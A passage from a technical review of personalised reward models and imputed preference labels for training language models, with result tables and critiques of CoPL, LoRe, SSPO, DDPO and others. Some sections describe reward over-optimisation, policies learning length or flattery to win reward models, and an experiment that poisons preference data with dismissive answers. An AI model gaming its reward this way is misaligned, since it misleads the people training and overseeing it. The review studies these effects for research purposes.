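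CoPL, the method of Choi and colleagues, starts from a network that links people to the answers they chose or rejected. Suppose users 1 and 3 compared none of the same pairs of answers, but each compared some of the same pairs as user 2. If user 2 agrees with both, CoPL can pass information along the links and infer that users 1 and 3 have similar tastes. It produces a list of numbers for each user, which a reward model uses to choose among eight small add-on modules when it scores new text. A new user gets a weighted average of the lists of people who liked the same answers, with more weight on those whose tastes best explain the new user's choices.

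### Accuracy with simulated and real people

The table shows how well each method predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. All the test pairs were new. The results for PAL, CoPL and LoRe come from their developers' own tests.

| Test | People | Comparisons from each new person | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, Reddit summaries | Simulated | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
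| CoPL, Reddit summaries | Simulated | 8 | 50.1% | 96.7% |
| CoPL, two groups of users | Simulated | 8 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| CoPL, four groups of users | Simulated | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% |
| LoRe, mixtures of reward models | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries, less training data | Real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries, more training data | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
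| LoRe, PRISM | Real | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The largest gains come from tests with simulated readers of Reddit summaries, and the design of those tests explains most of the gains. One group of readers always prefers the longer summary and the other always prefers the shorter one. In CoPL's test the groups are the same size, so any choice a shared model makes is right for exactly half the users. A personalised model only has to infer which group a user belongs to and then compare lengths.

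Real annotators of the same kind of summaries are much harder to predict. Bose and colleagues used 20 for training and 20 as new people. With 100 comparisons from each training annotator, LoRe was 6.2 points more accurate than the shared model. With 150, its lead shrank to 2.4 points, mainly because the shared model improved. Some of the benefit of personalisation in the first test may therefore have come from a shortage of data.

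LoRe's result on simulated users has the same limitation as CURATRON's recovery test, because the users fit LoRe's assumptions unusually well. Bose and colleagues created each user as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe is designed to find.

The PRISM result is the strongest evidence for personalisation, because PRISM recruited real people for their diversity. Bose and colleagues trained their method, LoRe, on 643 participants and tested it on another 643, using fewer than four comparisons on average to fit each new person. LoRe beat a single model shared by everyone by ten points. That gain is surprisingly large, since four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people, even if nobody chooses carelessly. The shared model may have been a weak baseline, because it had to learn 4,096 weights from about 2,500 comparisons, although LoRe had to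 learn even more weights from the same data.

PAL did less well on PRISM. It scored 70.8 percent for people in the training data, nearly matching LoRe, but 59.0 percent for new people, two points below the shared model. In CoPL's test with simulated summary readers, where each training user had made only eight comparisons, PAL scored 49.5 percent for new people, no better than chance. It had scored 91.6 percent on the same summaries in its developers' own test, which used a different set-up. A personalised model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, especially when there is little data per person.

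Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real users' choices between AI-generated images. It scored 70.0 percent, compared with 68.0 for the best earlier model trained on the same data. But a version with only one prototype, which can't represent differences in taste, also beat the earlier model, so the gain can't be credited to personalisation.

They suggest that real datasets might understate the value of a personalised model because many projects give annotators strict instructions on what counts as a good answer and check that they follow them. This removes the differences between annotators that such a model would learn. The results partly fit this explanation, since LoRe gained far more on PRISM than on the summaries. But the explanation also implies that hired annotators' judgments may be a poor basis for imputing the preferences of people who never received the instructions.

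### Where personalisation helps and where it hurts

CoPL's test with two groups shows what a small average gain can conceal. Choi and colleagues built the groups from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated group puts helpfulness first and the other honesty. They then separated the pairs on which the groups agree from those on which they disagree, using people who were in the training data:

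| | Shared model | CoPL | Separate model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 74.5% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Groups disagree | 49.9% | 56.9% | 57.7% |
| All pairs | 61.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

CoPL gained 7 points where the groups disagreed and lost 3.3 points where they agreed. Its average was higher because the groups disagreed on about half the pairs, judging by the figures in the table. If the same gains and losses applied elsewhere, personalisation would raise overall accuracy only where people disagreed on more than about a third of pairs. That threshold is rough because CoPL's scores on each kind of pair varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

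The separate models are a useful upper reference point because they were given each user's group and trained on labels for every pair in the training pool. They still predicted only 57.7 percent of the contested choices, so most of the remaining error comes from comparing the answers incorrectly, for instance on which one is more honest, rather than from misidentifying the user.

Missing judgments are much easier to predict for answers already in the training data than for new ones. Before training the reward model, Choi and colleagues tested the network on hidden pairs whose users and answers had appeared in its training data. It was right 84.8 percent of the time with two groups and 90.0 percent with four. On new pairs, the full reward model was right 63.8 percent of the time with two groups and 62.6 percent with four. A developer who tests imputation only by hiding cells in an existing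 table could greatly overestimate how well it will work on answers from a future model.

When Choi and colleagues made one of the two groups larger, accuracy rose for the majority and fell for the minority. This didn't happen with the summary readers, who disagree about everything. When groups agree on many pairs, only the pairs they disagree on show who belongs to the minority, and a small group contributes few of those. The lists of numbers still separated the two groups clearly, so the reward model apparently wasn't fully using the information the network had extracted.

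New users can be hard to place for a similar reason. Eight comparisons were usually enough in these simulations, but not if most were on pairs that everyone agrees about. Choi and colleagues suggest choosing informative pairs for new users to judge.

### Filling in every annotator's labels

In their 2023 study, Lowmanstone and colleagues also examined how imputation affects the range of opinion in a dataset. They filled in the missing labels in six datasets with three methods: two forms of matrix factorization and a neural network that predicts each annotator's label from the text.

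In the first test, imputation methods predicted a hidden 5 percent of the labels. The best method had a typical error of 0.9 points on a five-point sentiment scale and 3.7 points on a 25-point politeness scale. No method was best on every dataset.

Filling the gaps with neural collaborative filtering, the more accurate of the two factorization methods, lowered the variance of the labels in all six datasets, making people look more alike than they were. On the politeness scale, the variance fell by an average of 7 squared points per text.

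Some loss of variety is almost unavoidable when each gap gets the most likely value. The variance of people's labels $Y$, given what the data reveal about them, $X$, has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Filling each gap with its expected value keeps the predictable differences between people and removes the unpredictable ones. If 60 percent of a group would call a text offensive and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 40 percent, choosing the most likely label for each person records the group as unanimous. This can be the most accurate choice for each person and still misrepresent the group, which is a more serious problem when the missing entries are votes.

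The choice of method also changed what the group appeared to believe, even though the human labels were the same. For one statement about social norms, kernel matrix factorization predicted that far fewer annotators would choose the highest rating than had in the original data, while neural collaborative filtering increased the share choosing the second-highest.

The study's comparison of dataset maps before and after imputation is less reliable, because Lowmanstone and colleagues coded missing labels in the original data as 10, far outside most of the scales. Part of the apparent shift after imputation must come from removing those 10s. This problem doesn't affect the fall in variance or the differences between imputation methods, whose completed datasets have no missing labels.

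Imputed labels mostly made later predictions worse. A model trained on the completed data was less accurate than one trained on the original labels. The exception was the 30 annotators in each dataset who had labelled the least. ChatGPT predicted their hidden labels better when its prompt included 30 imputed examples alongside the real ones.

Two years later, Choi and colleagues found a milder loss with pairwise preferences. They used CoPL's network to label every pair for every user and trained the reward model on the result. Accuracy fell from 63.8 to 62.8 percent with two groups and from 62.6 to 62.3 percent with four, although these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The imputed labels were 85 to 90 percent accurate and there were thousands of times more of them than labels from users, but they did not improve the reward model's accuracy.

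### Pairs that isolate a single feature

The earlier example with weights on quality and length showed that ordinary held-out pairs can't reveal whether a reward model picks the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate one feature at a time, such as length or flattery. The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4 percent of these tests, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

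These tests deliberately remove the clues that usually help, so the error rate on a typical unjudged pair should be lower. The result is still relevant to training, because a policy can learn to make its answers longer or more flattering without making them better, and it will then produce pairs much like the ones in these tests.

Errors of this kind also show up in ordinary comparisons. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o disagreed with the human label in 419 cases, choosing the longer answer in 248 and the shorter in 171. Llama-4-Scout made slightly more errors, 431, but they were more balanced, with 232 favouring the longer answer. The two judges' accuracies differ by only one percentage point, but training on GPT-4o's labels would bias a policy more towards long answers than training on Llama-4-Scout's.

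### Which judgments are available to hide

Researchers can hide only judgments that people gave, so these tests cover only the pairs someone chose to have judged. In LoRe's test with mixtures of reward models, each pair was a simulated user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers. Those are the easiest pairs to predict, and the 93.3 percent accuracy would probably be lower for two answers ranked in the middle. PAL's test on images left out all pairs that users had marked as ties. For PRISM, Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations, so the "new people" were all fairly committed users.

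High accuracy on pairs like the ones people judged places only loose limits on accuracy across all pairs. Suppose 30 percent of all pairs resemble the ones people judged, and a model predicts 90 percent of those correctly. Its accuracy across all pairs could be anything from 27 to 97 percent, depending on the other 70 percent. Holding out more of the existing judgments for testing would make the 90 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

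Average accuracy can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a majority makes up 90 percent of users. One model predicts 75 percent of the majority's choices and 45 percent of the minority's, which averages 72 percent. Another predicts 70 percent for both groups. A developer who compares only the averages would choose the first model, even though it predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

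## Experiments that train models on imputed labels

A model trained on imputed labels can perform poorly even when the labels agree with most hidden human judgments, because a few errors in the same direction can harm the model more than many scattered ones. Researchers therefore also train models with and without imputed labels and compare the results.

Five such studies differ mainly in where the imputed labels come from. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots on labels from the robots' own reward model. SSRM, the self-training loop by He and colleagues described earlier, did the same for language models. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filled in labels by a simple rule. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SSPO, which imputes labels by comparing each answer's score with a threshold.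 *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduced LENS, which makes noisy copies of labelled pairs.

In the table, a win rate is the share of AlpacaEval 2 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo picks the trained model's answer over its own, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Original labels | Source of imputed labels | Without them | With them | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, robot opening a window | 400 comparisons | Reward model, if over 99.9% confident | 2,500 comparisons needed | 400 needed | Success at the task |
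| SSRM, Llama 3 8B | 43,750 pairs, 1/16 of the dataset | Reward model, if at least 80% confident | 68.8% correct | 84.2% correct | Labels in the RewardBench test |
| RRM, Gemma 2 9B | One for up to 14 imputed | On-topic answers beat off-topic ones | 33.5% win rate | 52.5% win rate | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SSPO, Mistral 7B | 611 pairs, plus 20,786 unlabelled answers | Score threshold | 17.0% win rate (DPO) | 26.7% win rate | GPT-4 Turbo |
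| LENS, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 pairs, 1/8 of the final dataset | Noisy copies of labelled pairs | Score of 1.43 | Score of 2.20 | Another reward model, Skywork |

People supplied the original labels for LENS, while a script generated SURF's. SSPO used the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 labelled, and SSRM used a mixture of human and AI labels.

### Self-training with fewer labels

He et al. pooled eight public datasets with about 700,000 comparisons and hid most of the labels. For Llama 3 8B, they kept one label in sixteen, and three rounds of self-training closed 88 percent of the gap to a model trained on every label, which scored 86.2 percent. For the smaller Gemma 2B, they kept one label in four, and accuracy rose from 52.4 to 62.5 percent, compared with 65.8 percent when trained on every label.

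Self-training probably reduced the number of labels Llama needed by closer to fourfold than sixteenfold. He and colleagues used only a sixteenth of the labels because Llama had little left to gain from unlabelled pairs once it had a quarter of the labels. Ordinary training on a quarter must therefore come close to the self-trained result. Even a sixteenth of this dataset is 43,750 comparisons, four times the number of pairs in MultiPref.

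Self-training preserved a bias in the original labels. In one part of RewardBench, where the better answer tends to be the simpler one, Gemma was right 50 percent of the time before any preference training, 36.0 percent after training on a quarter of the labels, and 35.7 percent after self-training. Its accuracy was still only 37.5 percent after training on all the labels, so imputation did not create the bias.

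He et al. also tested whether the better reward model produced a better policy. They had the Gemma reward model label the same data before and after self-training, and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 rated the policy trained on the earlier labels 1.76 out of 10, the one trained on the later labels 2.29, and the model before DPO 1.41. Self-training helped, but all three scores are very low. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the original labels, which would show how much imputing the labels reduced quality.

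Park and colleagues could measure exactly how well their policies performed because a simulator computes each task's true reward. With 400 comparisons, their robot learned to open a window as well as one trained on the true reward, while the method they built on had needed 2,500. On a walking task, imputed labels helped most with the fewest comparisons they tried (50 or 100), and a confidence threshold of 95 percent worked less well than higher thresholds.

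Their set-up favoured imputation. The script that replaced human labellers always chose the clip with more true reward, so its labels contained no noise. It also kept labelling new clips as the robot's behaviour changed, which helped keep the reward model accurate on what the robot was currently doing.

Part of the gain came from another kind of imputed label. Park and colleagues cut shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gave them the pair's label, assuming that a person would judge them the same way.

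### Labels by copying and by rule

LENS applies a similar idea to text. A small network takes an answer's embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and compresses it to 16 numbers. The network then adds a little random noise and expands the result into a new embedding. LENS labels a new embedding made from the preferred answer as better than one made from the rejected answer. Nobody could check these labels by reading, because the new embeddings have no text.

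Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how far copying can distort a preference. If $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the original embeddings and $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ their copies, the best available reward function $r$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$r(\hat e^+) - r(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r(e^+) - r(e^-) - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\varepsilon)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $d$ is the length of the compressed list and $\varepsilon$ is the error from compressing and expanding. The copied label is therefore safe when the original preference is strong. When the two answers are nearly tied, the copies may deserve the opposite label. If the original label is wrong, the copies usually repeat the mistake.

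The copies contain no new judgments, so the gain probably comes from keeping the reward model from fitting accidental features of the 1,000 pairs. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain. Tao and colleagues tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers, then scoring its pick with Skywork. With eight times the original data, LENS raised this score from 1.43 to 2.20. Adding noise directly to the embeddings gave 1.46, and drawing new embeddings from a normal distribution gave 0.94, worse than using no extra data.

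LENS also beat a method in which the language model wrote new answers and a separate, well-trained reward model labelled them. That method scored at most 1.93, and the score was 1.77 when the language model judged its own answers instead.

RRM, by contrast, adds information that the original comparisons lack. In an ordinary comparison both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can do well by rewarding length without using the prompt. Liu and colleagues add the answers to two other prompts. An answer to the right prompt beats an answer to a different one, and two off-topic answers tie. Each comparison then has six answers and 15 pairs, and this rule determines the labels for 14 of those pairs.

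A long off-topic answer now loses to a short relevant one, so length predicts the label less accurately. This partly solves the earlier problem of quality and length always rising together. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, and the policy trained with it improved much more.

The rule assumes that even the rejected answer to a prompt is acceptable. This fails when a user asks for something dangerous and the rejected answer provides it, because the rule then ranks that answer above an irrelevant but harmless one. The rule also cannot rank two relevant answers, such as one that flatters the user and one that doesn't.

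### A threshold for single answers

SSPO labels answers one at a time, so it can use ordinary question-and-answer data without pairs. The score of an answer is its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under the policy, multiplied by a constant. Answers above a threshold $\delta$ count as winners and the rest as losers. Lee and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the estimated share of wrong labels,

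$$R(\delta) = P(\text{win}) \int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p(r \mid \text{win})\, dr + P(\text{lose}) \int_{\delta}^{\infty} p(r \mid \text{lose})\, dr$$

The first term counts winners below the threshold and the second counts losers above it. The labelled pairs supply the two distributions of scores, and training updates the threshold as the scores change. At first the policy learns only from the labelled pairs. Their weight then declines to a minimum, which is 2.9 percent when there are 611 labelled pairs.

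Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every chosen answer in the labelled data scores above some threshold and every rejected answer scores below it. The proof requires the two groups' scores to be very far apart. For 611 pairs and 95 percent certainty, the averages must differ by about nine standard deviations if both groups are equally spread out. Their own plots show that the two groups' scores overlap heavily early in training.

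Using a single threshold also means comparing answers to different prompts, but Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. For example, an answer can score highly because its wording is predictable rather than because people would prefer it.

With Mistral and 611 pairs, SSPO had a win rate of 26.7 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the best rival, which also imputes labels. With Llama 3 and the same pairs, SSPO had a win rate of 14.8 percent and SSRM 14.9 percent. When both had ten times as many pairs, SSPO's win rate rose to 20.7 percent and SSRM's to 15.1 percent.

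Some of the gain may come from imitation, because training makes an answer with a winning label more probable, much as ordinary training on good examples does. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a rival model answered a question about sewing on a button in two sentences, while SSPO's model wrote a step-by-step guide much like one in the unlabelled data.

Lee and colleagues also varied the assumed share of winners from 10 to 90 percent, which changes both the threshold and the weights. With 6,113 labelled pairs, Mistral's win rate stayed between 25.6 and 30.0 percent, well above the best rival's 19.1. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that training on the extra answers matters more than labelling them correctly. Training on the same answers with random labels would test this.

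A small artificial experiment raises the same doubt. The task was to prefer short words to long ones, and the researchers reversed half of the labels. With ten labelled pairs, SSPO chose correctly 75.7 percent of the time. Five correct labels and five reversed ones give no information about whether to prefer short or long words, so this accuracy must come from something else, such as the starting model or the choice of settings. With 100 pairs, accuracy fell to 56.3 percent.

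### Training on repaired preferences

Nguyen and colleagues trained models to test the part of CURATRON that repairs corrupted labels. No labels were missing, so the experiment provides little evidence about filling gaps. It also used GPT-4 models in place of human raters. GPT-4 rated up to 34 answers to each of 80 prompts to produce the original preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models.

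To corrupt the data, Nguyen and colleagues added five dismissive answers to each prompt, such as a refusal to spend time on the question. They made each dismissive answer appear to beat 45 percent of the real answers at least 70 percent of the time, and made some of the best answers look barely better than weaker ones. They then paired the three top-ranked answers to each prompt with 21 low-ranked ones for training, and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each version of the data.

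| Training data | Win rate | Average length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Repaired | 10.84% | 1,718 |

By a rough count, the attack altered only about a fifth of the comparisons for each prompt, but ranking the answers before forming training pairs made the damage much worse. A dismissive answer that reached the top three became the chosen answer in seven training pairs, and the policy learned to write similar answers.

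The attack was also easy to detect because the clean tables had rank 2 by construction, whereas a table of real human votes would contain noise from the start.

Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why the repaired data worked better than the original. A likely reason is that the repair kept the dismissive answers but moved them to the bottom of the ranking. Up to 5 of the 21 rejected answers to each prompt could then be dismissive, and the policy would learn to avoid such answers. The original data had none, so a policy trained on it could not learn this.

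Chance may also have played a part. The gap of 2.64 points is nearly four standard errors, but those errors reflect only the sample of test questions, not variation between training runs, and each dataset apparently had just one run. Adding the same five answers to the bottom of the original rankings and training several times would separate these explanations. Until then, the result is no reason to think that repaired preferences are better than the ones they replace.

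### How much label error training tolerates

Researchers usually study label errors by reversing labels at random. If they reverse a share $f$ of the labels, a preference of $p$ appears as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When 40 percent of labels are reversed, an answer that people prefer 88 percent of the time appears to be preferred 58 percent of the time. For closely matched answers, reversing a fraction $f$ of the labels leaves each with about $(1-2f)^2$ as much information as before, so 100 labels with 40 percent reversed carry about as much information as 4 with none reversed.

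Reversed labels often harm DPO less than these figures suggest. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data fell only from 84.5 to 79.6 percent as the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 40 percent. The drop was larger in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), where the same change lowered DPO's scores by 15.6 to 19.4 points in four tests. Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, lost 3.9 to 12.4 points in those tests.

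Those four tests compared the policy with the model before preference training, which is fairly easy to beat. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, a DPO policy trained on the unaltered labels. DPO trained with 10 percent of labels reversed won 45.9 percent of the time against this baseline, and DPO trained with 30 percent reversed won 34.5 percent of the time, as scored by a Skywork reward model.

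The paper's proposed method gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable. It beat the same opponent 53.4 percent of the time with 10 percent of the labels reversed and 55.1 percent of the time with 30 percent reversed. Reversing more labels cannot make the data more informative, so at least some of this advantage must come from something other than undoing the added errors.

By the formula above, three labels that are right 80 percent of the time are worth about one accurate label. This holds only if their errors are independent, and errors in imputed labels often aren't.

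*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to this situation by letting the chance of a reversal depend on the prompt and answers. DPO was again among the methods that deteriorated fastest. A version of DPO that estimates each pair's chance of reversal held up well, and its estimates clearly separated reversed labels from correct ones. Wrong labels may be harder to detect when they are imputed. If a reward model always favours the longer answer, its errors follow a consistent pattern and may not stand out from the correct labels.

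### Over-optimisation over repeated rounds

Label errors can also do more damage the longer training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, whose scores served as imputed labels for answers the gold model had not labelled. As training continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

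Collecting new labels between rounds of training reduces over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also simulated this with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

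The benefit depends on new judgments, as in the proof by Kim and colleagues, so it does not extend to self-training. Self-training also levelled off, but for a different reason. Gemma's accuracy in SSRM was 55.3, 62.2 and 62.5 percent after successive rounds, and He and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of what it could learn.

### A group that supplied few labels

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested what happens to a minority group that supplies 1 to 20 percent of the labels. It started from MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then improves the policy for whichever group is worse off. With few labels, the minority's reward model is inaccurate, so the policy may still serve that group badly.

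Their alternative fills gaps in the minority's data by using everyone's labels. It assumes that group $u$ has reward weights

$$\theta_u = B\, w_u$$

where $B$ is a table of features that all groups share and $w_u$ is a short list that says how much each feature matters to the group. This is the same low-rank assumption that LoRe makes about individuals.

The majority and minority groups were simulated. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone. For school mathematics, the majority cared mostly about brevity, and the minority mostly about being guided by questions. The table shows how well the policy's answers scored by the minority's standard.

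| Minority's share of labels | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15 percent of the labels, probably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared features limited its model. Both methods scored far below what a policy could reach with the true rewards.

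The mathematics results are also odd. With separate models, the minority's score was lower at 5 percent than at 1 percent, and with shared features it fell as the minority supplied more labels. Mukherjee and colleagues report margins of error of 0.004 or less, but these declines suggest that the margins leave out much of the variation between training runs.

Their theory is more optimistic than the experiments. The bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of labels when each group has a separate model, but with the square root of the total number from all groups when the models share features. For a minority that supplies 1 percent of the labels, sharing features would make the bound about a tenth as large, other things being equal.

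But this can't hold for every group. If a group supplied no labels, nothing in the data would determine its list $w_u$, no matter how many labels other people supplied. Learning how much each feature matters to a minority requires that minority's own judgments, although other people's judgments can show which features matter to somebody.

### AI judges and the missing human test

AI judges similar to the source of the labels measured many of these gains. SSPO was trained on GPT-4's labels, Nguyen and colleagues' models were trained on GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo judged both. A reward model scored most of the LENS results. GPT-4 also directly compared two models trained on answers picked by different reward models, and in 61 percent of cases it preferred the model that used LENS.

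If the judge and the labels share a bias, a model that learns the bias will score higher in the evaluation even if its answers are no better. Suppose people are evenly split between plain answers and answers full of headings, while the model that supplies the labels and the model that judges the results both choose the answer with headings 60 percent of the time. A policy that learns to add headings will win 60 percent of its comparisons against plain answers, although people like its answers no better. Correcting for length removes one such bias but leaves others.

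SURF avoids this problem because the simulator measures success directly, but most conversations have no such measure. RewardBench has fixed labels, so it can test a reward model, but it cannot show whether people like what a policy trained with that model writes.

None of the main results in these studies comes from asking new people to compare the final models. The cost of doing so would be modest. If people prefer one model's answers 55 percent of the time, about 780 independent comparisons are enough to detect the difference with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is far fewer than the 43,750 comparisons that He and colleagues started from.

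## Correcting imputed labels with a sample of human ones

Developers can use a few hundred fresh human judgments during training as well as to test the finished model. If people judge a random sample of the pairs that a model has labelled, called an audit sample, a developer can measure how the human and model labels differ and correct for the difference during training. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

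### Measuring an error and subtracting it

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A reward model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 65 percent of them. People judge 500 other pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer the longer answer in 55 percent. The reward model picks the longer answer in 64 percent of the same 500 pairs, overstating the preference by 9 points. Subtracting those 9 points from 65 percent gives a corrected estimate of 56 percent.

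The same sum can be written as 55 + (65 − 64). The bracket compares the reward model with itself on two random samples, so its average is zero however biased the reward model is. It adjusts only for luck in which pairs ended up in the audit sample. Because it averages zero, the developer can also multiply it by any weight λ without introducing bias. If people and the reward model disagree on 21 percent of the audited pairs, the choice of λ has these effects:

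| λ | Estimate | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 55.0% | ±4.4 points |
| 1 (full correction) | 56.0% | ±4.0 points |
| 0.57 (best weight) | 55.6% | ±3.6 points |

With the best weight, 500 human labels and 10,000 imputed ones together give an estimate as precise as about 730 human labels would alone. The imputed labels add as much precision as about 230 more human labels would.

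For training, the same idea applies to the loss. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\lambda) = L_n + \lambda\,\big(L_N^f - L_n^f\big)$$

$L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ audited pairs with their human labels. $L_N^f$ is the average loss on the $N$ other pairs with labels from the imputing model $f$. $L_n^f$ is the average loss on the audited pairs with $f$'s labels instead. At λ = 1, the developer trains on the imputed labels and subtracts the error they cause on the audited pairs. For any λ, the expected loss is the same as if humans had labeled every pair.

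*DeDPO*, the method for image generators mentioned earlier, shows how the correction affects individual pairs. Unaudited pairs keep their imputed label. On an audited pair, the correction moves the imputed label towards the human one by the gap between the two, multiplied by the total number of pairs divided by the number audited.

Suppose 25 of 100 similar pairs are audited, and $f$ always picks answer A, which counts as 1, while B counts as 0. People prefer A in 15 of the audited pairs and B in 10. Those 10 pairs get a label of 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the other 90 keep a label of 1. The average label is (90 − 30)/100 = 0.6, which equals the share of audited pairs in which people preferred A.

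A label of −3 makes sense only as part of an average. On a single pair with that label, the loss falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of B. A model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs can keep lowering its loss this way, so the correction works best when training stops early or the model has to treat similar pairs alike.

The correction also fails if $f$ learned from the audited labels. A reward model that has memorised its training pairs matches the human labels on those pairs, so its measured error is close to zero even if it labels new pairs badly. The *DeDPO* paper gives this as a reason to prefer labels from a separately trained model over self-training. In strict imputation, the developer therefore has to set aside some of the dataset's human judgments for the audit. With 1,000 judgments, the developer could train the reward model on 500 and audit it with the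 other 500.

### Corrected training in practice

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the λ = 1 correction to language models in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, calling the method debiased DPO (DDPO). To imitate a poor AI judge, they reversed a random 40 percent of the labels in a preference dataset. They then restored the true labels on a random 20 percent of pairs, which served as the audit sample. They trained ordinary DPO on the same data, including the restored labels, so about 32 percent of its labels were wrong.

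In a further test on dialogue, a small AI model supplied the imputed labels and a larger one stood in for the human labelers. Their labels matched on 62 percent of pairs. The table shows win rates when the models generated text with little randomness. The opponents differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Source of errors | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
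|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random reversal | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries | Random reversal | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | Random reversal | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue | Weaker AI judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

GPT-4o mini supplied the "true" labels for the film reviews, so that result involved no human preferences. People supplied those labels for the summaries and the first dialogue test.

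Random reversals favour no kind of answer, so they test resistance to noise more than to systematic bias. The test in the last row is closer to the problem with imputed labels. In that test, the correction closed 60 percent of the gap to all true labels, compared with 92 percent in the other dialogue test, although the labels were about equally accurate. The comparison is only suggestive because the answers and the evaluator also differed between the two tests.

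A more serious weakness is that Xia and colleagues do not report results for DPO trained only on the restored 20 percent. By the formula in the previous section, a label from a set with 40 percent reversed carries about 4 percent as much information as an accurate one. In every 100 pairs, the 80 noisy labels therefore carry about as much information as three accurate ones, while the other 20 labels are already accurate. For a simple estimate of an evenly split preference, λ = 1 would give nearly twice the variance of using the human labels alone. The best λ, 0.16, would reduce the variance by only 3 percent.

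The human labels may account for most of DDPO's advantage, because the correction gives them far more influence than they have in an ordinary mixture. Results for a companion method, DIPO, which does not assume Bradley-Terry, support this. A version that gave the human labels extra weight had a higher win rate in all seven comparisons.

Xia and colleagues also allow the audited answers to come from a different model than the imputed ones, for example when a developer uses human labels from a public dataset. They weight each audited pair by how much more likely the developer's own model is to write its two answers. If the two models' probabilities differ by an average of 5 percent per word, the weight can reach about 17,000 for one 200-word answer and about 300 million for a pair. One pair could then outweigh the rest of the audit sample, so it is much safer to audit pairs from the developer's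 own model.

The *DeDPO* experiments do include training on the human labels alone. They used 1,250 pairs labelled by humans and 3,750 labelled by an AI model, Qwen2.5-VL. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer. SD1.5 and SDXL are image generators, and FiFA and HPDv2 are the sources of the training pairs.

| Training labels | FiFA, SD1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
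|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
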